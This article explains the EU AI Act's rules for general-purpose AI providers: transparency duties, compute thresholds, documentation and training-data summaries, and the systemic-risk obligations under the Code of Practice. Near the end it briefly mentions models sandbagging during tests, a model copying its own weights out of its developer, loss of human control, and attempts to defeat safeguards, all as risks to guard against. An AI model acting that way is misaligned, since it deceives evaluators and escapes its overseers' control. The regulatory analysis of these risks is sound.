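# Transparency duties for general-purpose AI providers compared with systemic-risk obligations

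## Two sets of rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It was adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions concern particular uses of AI. The Act prohibits a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as border control and policing. Chapter V instead concerns general-purpose AI models, which are the large language models and similar programs that companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and many other products.

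Chapter V of the EU AI Act contains two sets of rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the first, every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it and disclose certain facts about it. Under the second, companies whose models are among the most capable must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models carry. Whether the second set applies depends mostly on how much computing power the developer used to train the model.

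### Models, systems and providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the changes legislators made in July 2026. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

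According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses GPT models to generate its answers. The duties in Chapter V concern models, while those in other chapters concern systems, so a company that puts its own model into its own chatbot can have both kinds.

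The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based anywhere in the world and need not charge for the model. Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement of Chapter V on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

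Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, and the repository's host is not. A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it under its own name is also the provider. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through downloads, cloud services, mobile apps or a programming interface. It also includes purely internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

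A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that integrates a model into a tool for screening job applicants. The Act's definition also includes companies that build on their own model, so one firm can be both the model's provider and a downstream provider.

An American developer may supply a model to an American customer that sells a product containing it in France. The Commission then regards the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

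### The two tiers

The first tier covers all providers. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

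The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers must also meet the first-tier duties, and the open-source exemptions do not apply.

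The Commission's AI Office supervises providers in both tiers. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose.

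### How a model reaches each tier

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no measurable threshold, so the Commission's guidelines add a test based on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

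That is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on a large amount of data. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that several of the models behind the earlier figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

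The test is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets its criteria, since it generates text, but is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. An unusually versatile model can fall within the rules even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can change the 10^23 threshold by revising its own guidelines, but it must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has described the 10^25 threshold as under review, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*,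 which includes the July 2026 changes, still uses that figure.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, developers can approximate the compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes. The factor is 6 because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the text through the network and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

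If a firm trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model but below 10^25, so the model stays in the first tier. If the firm then trains a successor with 120 billion parameters on the same data, the compute is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which the firm would report as 1.1 × 10^25, and the successor falls in the second tier. With this much data, a model enters the second tier at about 111 billion parameters.

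The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For one model trained on Nvidia's H100 chips, it assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and that the chips achieved 50% of it. On those assumptions, the 120-billion-parameter model would take about six million chip-hours to train, or 25 days on 10,000 chips.

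Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so the successor's true figure could be anywhere between about 7.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. Whether the firm has to notify the Commission depends on its best estimate.

The 10^25 test uses cumulative compute, which includes work the formula leaves out, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data. A developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of a larger model from which it distilled the current one. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the firm's 70-billion-parameter model could change tiers after release. Another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of work that counts would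 take it over the threshold.

Developers allocate computing well in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate its model's training compute before the main run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance by submitting benchmark results that show it trails the most advanced models. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is stronger for a model 8% above it than for one several times above it. Safeguards do not help the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigated risks still has risks that somebody must manage. The second-tier duties apply while the Commission decides, and they end only if it agrees with the provider.

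The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

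### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. Teichmann gives the example of a start-up that fine-tunes an open-source language model for legal advice. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

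For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens. A start-up that fine-tunes it on a few million pages of case law uses far less. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. This can be far stricter than a limit based on the original compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on only about 80 billion tokens. So if a developer keeps both its compute and the size of its training data secret, some of its customers could become providers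 when they would not have if they had known the figures.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the second-tier duties.

### The timetable

The duties and the power to enforce them began a year apart, and older models have longer to comply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the first two dates below, and its *General FAQ* gives the third.

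| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers in both tiers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

A developer that released one model in July 2025 and another that September therefore had two more years to make the older model comply, while the newer one had to comply from release.

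The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main change to the timetable was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights through their use or their role in a regulated product. Technical standards for these systems were behind schedule, as were the national bodies meant to oversee them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

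The amendment changed some procedures in Chapter V, such as which body assesses a code of practice. It did not change the two tiers, the 10^25 threshold or the dates in the table. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on schedule six days later.

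## What every provider must disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare four documents, but only the summary of training content has to be public. Providers must give the technical documentation to the authorities on request and a shorter set of information to downstream providers. They can keep the copyright policy internal.

### Documentation for the authorities

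The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and give the results of the model's evaluation. The provider has to send it to the AI Office and the national authorities that supervise AI systems only when they request it.

Section 1 of Annex XI to the European Union's AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must state what tasks the model is for, what kinds of system it can be built into, and which uses are allowed. It must give the model's release date and distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. It must explain and justify its main design choices. It must say where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked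 for unsuitable material and bias. It must also report the computing power and time used for training, and the model's energy consumption, which the provider can estimate from the computing power if it has no measurement.

These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can write less. Article 53 requires every provider to document the results of its model's evaluation, but the annex lists evaluation results only in its second section, which covers systemic-risk models.

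### Information for downstream providers

Downstream providers need to know what a model can and cannot do, both to build on it and to meet their own legal duties. *Recital 101*, in the Act's preamble, gives this as the reason for requiring separate documentation for them. For instance, a software firm that builds a tool for screening job applicants has to comply with the rules for high-risk systems even though it did not train the model inside its product.

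The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents. Much of it repeats the general description in Annex XI, but it adds practical details such as the software versions the model needs, how it works with outside hardware and software, and the maximum length of its inputs and outputs. It covers the type, origin and curation methods of the training data. It does not include training compute, energy consumption or the reasons for design choices.

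According to the European Commission's guidance, the provider must supply this information without waiting for a request. It can still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property. A downstream provider that thinks a model provider has broken the rules in Articles 53 to 55 can complain to the Commission. The Commission described the procedure in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), two days before its enforcement powers began.

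### The Model Documentation Form

Article 53 does not prescribe a format for either set of documents, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers one form for both. Signatories commit to having ready all the information covered by the form when they place a model on the market, though they can use another format.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows whether each field is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. It recommends lengths for many fields, such as 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. These add up to about 3,000 words, less than half of which goes to downstream providers.

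All three recipients get the provider's name, the release dates, the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Only the authorities learn how the provider designed the training process, how it obtained and selected its data, and how it checked the data for illegal content and bias. Only downstream providers get instructions for integrating the model and details of the hardware and software it needs.

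Providers must report several numbers in more detail to some recipients than to others. The table shows this for the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which the firm trained on 15 trillion tokens. The figures assume 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The last column shows what the firm must include in its public training-content summary.

| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
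|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion | Not required |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not required | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not required | Not required |
| Training time | 15 days, or about 1.5 × 10^5 chip-days | Less than 1 month | Not required | Not required |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Not required | Not required |

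The form covers less than the Act requires in two places. Annex XII requires providers to tell downstream providers the number of parameters, while the form gives them only a range. The form also has no field for evaluation results, so a first-tier provider that completes only the form will leave out information that Article 53 requires.

The missing compute figure matters to companies that fine-tune the model. If they cannot estimate the original compute, they become providers when their fine-tuning uses more than about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a dense model, a start-up could calculate a minimum from the parameter range and the public summary. At least 50 billion parameters and more than 10 trillion tokens imply at least 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission accepted that as an estimate, the start-up's limit would be a third of it, or 10^24 FLOP, about 30 times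 the limit that applies without an estimate.

Signatories also commit to publishing contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. If a downstream provider needs more than the form contains to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office sets its own deadline in each request. Signatories must update the documentation when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

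The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, in particular when checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. Everyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of this information, but does not require them to.

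A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, notes that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so authorities do not have to assume that a signatory complies with the law. Harmonised European standards would give providers that presumption for the duties they cover.

### The copyright policy

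EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. The Act does not require the provider to publish the policy or send it to anyone.

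In the Code's copyright chapter, available from the European Commission, signatories commit to writing the policy as a single document and making particular people responsible for it. The Code encourages them to publish a summary. Most of the other commitments concern web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the internet:

- Crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers.
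- They must avoid websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- They must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs.

These commitments cover crawlers that the signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. They do not cover a dataset that someone else compiled earlier for other purposes, although copyright law still applies to the works in it.

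Signatories must also take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The Code encourages signatories that also run a search engine to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a website's place in the search index.

This chapter requires signatories to make some information public. They must tell rightsholders which crawlers they use and how those crawlers handle opt-outs, and must offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. They also need a contact point and an online complaints procedure. A signatory can follow all of these measures and still infringe copyright, because following the Code shows only that it has an adequate policy.

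### The training-content summary

The Code is voluntary, but providers must use the Commission's template for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not the data is copyrighted. It excludes material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on that material. The summary is meant to help people exercise their legal rights, chiefly under copyright and data protection law, and to inform researchers and downstream providers.

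**General information.** The first part identifies the provider and the model, and any other model on which the provider based it. The provider then ticks the types of data it used and chooses one of three size ranges for each:

| Type of data | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
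| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The ranges are so broad that two companies could both tick the middle box for text even if one used 5,000 times as much as the other. The provider also describes the languages and kinds of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code, and gives the month it last collected data.

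**Public datasets** are collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download free of charge, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to each large one, and can describe the others in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the provider used for that type of data, measured after filtering. For example, a company that used 9 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name any that supplied more than 270 billion tokens. Providers cannot split a dataset to bring the pieces under 3%.

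For private datasets licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives, the provider only has to confirm that it has licensing agreements and say whether the data are text, images, audio or video. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, it must name the main ones if their use is publicly known and otherwise give a general description.

A provider that scraped data from websites, or paid someone else to do so, must name the crawlers, explain their purpose and behaviour, and state the collection period. It must also describe the kinds of website scraped and list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

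A big company that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, while a start-up that scraped the same number would have to list 1,000. The 1,000-domain cap helps a small company only if it has scraped more than 20,000 domains.

The list contains only domain names, such as example.com, not the pages or works taken from them. A newspaper on the list can learn that the provider used its website, but not which articles. A newspaper that is not on the list can ask the provider whether its site is in the training data. The Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith, but answering is voluntary.

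**User data.** The provider must say whether it trained the model on people's conversations with its AI products, and whether it used data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it did use data from other services, it must describe those services in general terms. This part excludes data that business customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own purposes.

**Synthetic data.** A provider that trained its model on the output of other AI models must name any general-purpose models among them that are on the market. For the others, including its own unreleased models, it must give a general description, which may have to cover their training data. This prevents a company from hiding its sources by training one model on them and a second model on the first one's output. A developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one must therefore disclose the larger one,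 even though the larger model's training compute does not count towards the 10^25 threshold.

The provider must also describe any remaining sources, such as books it scanned or examples that people wrote or labelled for it.

**Opt-outs and illegal content.** In the last part, the provider says whether it has signed the Code and describes how it respected copyright opt-outs before and during data collection. It should describe the opt-out methods it recognised and, where relevant, those its dataset suppliers recognised. It also describes in general terms how it kept out or removed material that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Keyword filters and blocklists are typical methods.

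The provider must publish the summary on its website no later than the model's release, and include it wherever it distributes the model. According to the European Commission, a provider that trains the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it significantly. Models can share one summary if its contents would be identical for each. Providers of models from before August 2025 can leave gaps if they cannot find the information or would need disproportionate effort to retrieve it, but they must identify and justify each gap.

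### What providers can keep confidential

According to the explanatory notice, the required level of detail varies by source to protect providers' trade secrets. Providers must disclose the least about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. They must disclose more about public datasets, because these are already open to everyone. The Commission asked for specific details only where it thought people needed them to exercise their rights.

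A provider can leave out of its summary individual works, the names of companies from which it licensed data, private datasets whose use is not public knowledge, and domains outside the top 10%. It can also keep secret the exact proportions in which it mixed its sources and how it selected data to make the model more capable. Two developers could therefore use the same sources in very different proportions and still publish similar summaries.

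The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and request corrections. It does not check whether particular works are in the training data, so a rightsholder who wants to prove that must use the ordinary remedies in copyright law or try mediation.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and how to use it. The European Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model.

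A model with public weights can fall outside the open-source exemption if its licence restricts who may use it or how. Systemic-risk models never qualify, and exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary.

The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release already gives people much of what they need. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but cannot tell from them how much energy or computing power the training took, or why the developer made its design choices. Providers of closed models must document this information for the AI Office, but providers of exempt models do not have to.

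### Representatives for providers outside the EU

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative could be a law firm or a specialist company, provided it is based in the EU.

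The representative must check that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other obligations. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, an online guide to the provision, adds that the representative must keep copies of the documents for ten years, give the AI Office information on request and assist with investigations. Authorities can contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it.

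Under *Article 54* of the EU AI Act, the representative must also end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. Since a provider from outside the EU cannot place a model on the market without a representative, it would need to find another before releasing its next model. Providers of open-source models are exempt on the same conditions as before.

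### Article 50 and AI systems

Article 50 of the Act also deals with transparency, but it concerns AI systems and what people see when they use them. It applies whether or not a system contains a general-purpose model. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act gives two duties to the companies that provide such systems:

- They must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
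- They must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. This does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have other duties. They must tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them, and must disclose deepfakes. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Some law enforcement uses are exempt.

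These duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after those in Article 53. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendment deferred only parts of Article 50, mainly the duty to mark generated content. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while those that released a system after 2 August had to mark its output from the start. The grace period did not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system.

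The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, covers marking and labelling generated content. Under the changes that the European Parliament and Council made in July, the Commission assesses this code and can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

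A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model has duties under both articles. It would normally deal only with the AI Office for both, because that office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, with some exceptions, such as systems in certain regulated products.

### What the example firm must produce

Suppose that the firm with the 70-billion-parameter model is a large American company that has signed the Code. It keeps the model's weights private, sells access through a programming interface, and released the model in the EU in September 2026. The Act requires it to produce five things:

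1. Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. The firm can use the Model Documentation Form, but should add its evaluation results.
2. Documentation for the companies that build on the model, which can be the parts of the form meant for downstream providers.
3. A copyright policy, which the firm may keep private.
4. A public training-content summary on the Commission's template, which the firm must post on its website and wherever it distributes the model.
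5. A written mandate appointing a representative in the EU.

As a signatory, the firm must also publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use, information about its web crawlers, and a way for rightsholders to complain.

If the firm offers a chatbot based on the model, Article 50 requires it to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. The grace period would not cover a chatbot first released in September.

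If the firm had released the model free of charge under an open-source licence and published the weights and the other required information, Articles 53 and 54 would require only the copyright policy and the training-content summary. Even with a closed model, the firm does not have to send the AI Office any documents unless the office asks for them.

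## What providers of the largest models must do in addition

The provider of a systemic-risk model has every duty described so far, even if it releases the model as open source. It must also notify the Commission about the model and meet four further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act sets these out in four short paragraphs, and the Code of Practice explains in about 40 pages how a company can meet them.

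### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks, with enough information to show that its model has crossed the 10^25 threshold or will do so. If the provider does not notify the Commission, and the Commission learns of the model another way, it can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

A provider that argues in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient evidence. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The duties apply in the meantime, so even a provider that expects the Commission to accept its argument has to prepare to meet them.

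The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Articles 52 and 55 do not require anyone to publish anything else.

### The four duties in Article 55

The text and recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explain what each duty involves.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, such as give weapon-making instructions it would normally refuse to provide. The recitals emphasise testing before the model's first release. The testers can be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders.

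The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that come from the model's development, release or use, so this work starts before the model is on the market and continues afterwards. The recitals mention internal accountability rules, monitoring after release and cooperation with the companies that build on the model.

If the model causes a serious incident, the provider must report the incident and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

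The last duty is to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The threats in the recitals include theft, accidental leaks and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the provider's monitoring or restrictions, so this duty supports the other three.

Section 2 of Annex XI adds to the technical documentation that every provider must prepare. The provider of a systemic-risk model must describe in detail how it evaluated the model and what the results were. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, any changes it made to the model through alignment or fine-tuning, and how the software components of the system fit together. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, along with the rest of what the annex requires.

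Article 55 does not state how much risk is too much or what level of security is adequate, so most of the practical detail comes from the Code. Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

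### Writing a safety framework

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. Together they describe a process that a signatory follows before it releases a model and repeats when circumstances change.

The signatory first writes a safety framework explaining how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The framework must set out risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability at which a risk becomes more serious. One tier for biological weapons might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. For each tier, the company outlines the safeguards it would need once a model reaches it. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

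The company must explain in its framework who is responsible for what. The Code presumes that a company's arrangements are good enough if, among other things, a senior manager who does not run research or product development monitors the risk process. The company must also disclose in the framework whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to develop or release a model.

The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is still suitable and whether it has followed the framework. It must record any lapses and the reasons for them in the review.

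### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must examine four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for instance if a model makes it much easier for someone to build a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, such as large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure.
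- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The signatory must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The signatory can conclude that one of these is not a systemic risk of its model, but it cannot drop any of the four risks above. McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) that the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside these four when it described the new rules in July 2026.

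For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, then gathers evidence on how likely and how severe it would be. The evidence includes model evaluations and information from other sources, such as incident databases and expert interviews. The final estimate can be a probability or a sum of money, but Samwald and colleagues also accept a verbal rating such as "moderate".

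The Code is most detailed on evaluation quality, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could because it detects a test. Where appropriate, they need access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough time for most evaluations.

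Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if a signatory searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that add no material risk, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have been through the full process.

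### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

The signatory compares its findings with the criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. It can continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, depending on the problem, it might have to delay the release, limit who can use the model or withdraw one already on the market. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding.

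Under the Code, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office. The criteria must include at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so a company cannot define tiers only up to its current model's abilities.

Competition between developers makes this decision harder. A company might want to reserve the right to release a riskier model if its rivals have already done so. The AI Office discussed such "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures.

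### Safeguards and security

Signatories must choose safeguards that still work when people try to defeat them, for example by rewording a forbidden request or fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. The Code leaves the choice to the company, but its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first.

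The provider must take its method of release into account. A provider that sells access through a programming interface can add a filter later or suspend an abusive customer, but one that publishes the weights can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. It therefore needs to be more confident in its safeguards before release.

A signatory must state which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for outside groups without government backing. Insiders include AI models, because a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company. The Code describes the outside groups as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company that expects government hackers to attack must plan for them too, although the Code does not name them.

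An appendix lists specific measures. For example, companies should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and check at least every six months who has access. They should also run background checks on staff with access and isolate models in sandboxes. A company can use other measures instead if they achieve the same purpose.

The Code's security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker one. The commitment also ends when the company publishes the model's weights. The legal duty in Article 55 contains neither exception, although "adequate" protection presumably requires less when the weights are already public.

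### The Model Report

Before releasing a model, the signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report applies the framework's general method to that model and explains why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also state what would make that conclusion wrong, so that the signatory and the AI Office know when to reconsider it.

The report must contain all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples let the AI Office see some of the model's behaviour for itself, and it can ask for more. The company must also include available reports from outside evaluators and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six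 months.

Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide an interim version without delay that gives its reasons for going ahead and describes any developments that change the wider risk landscape.

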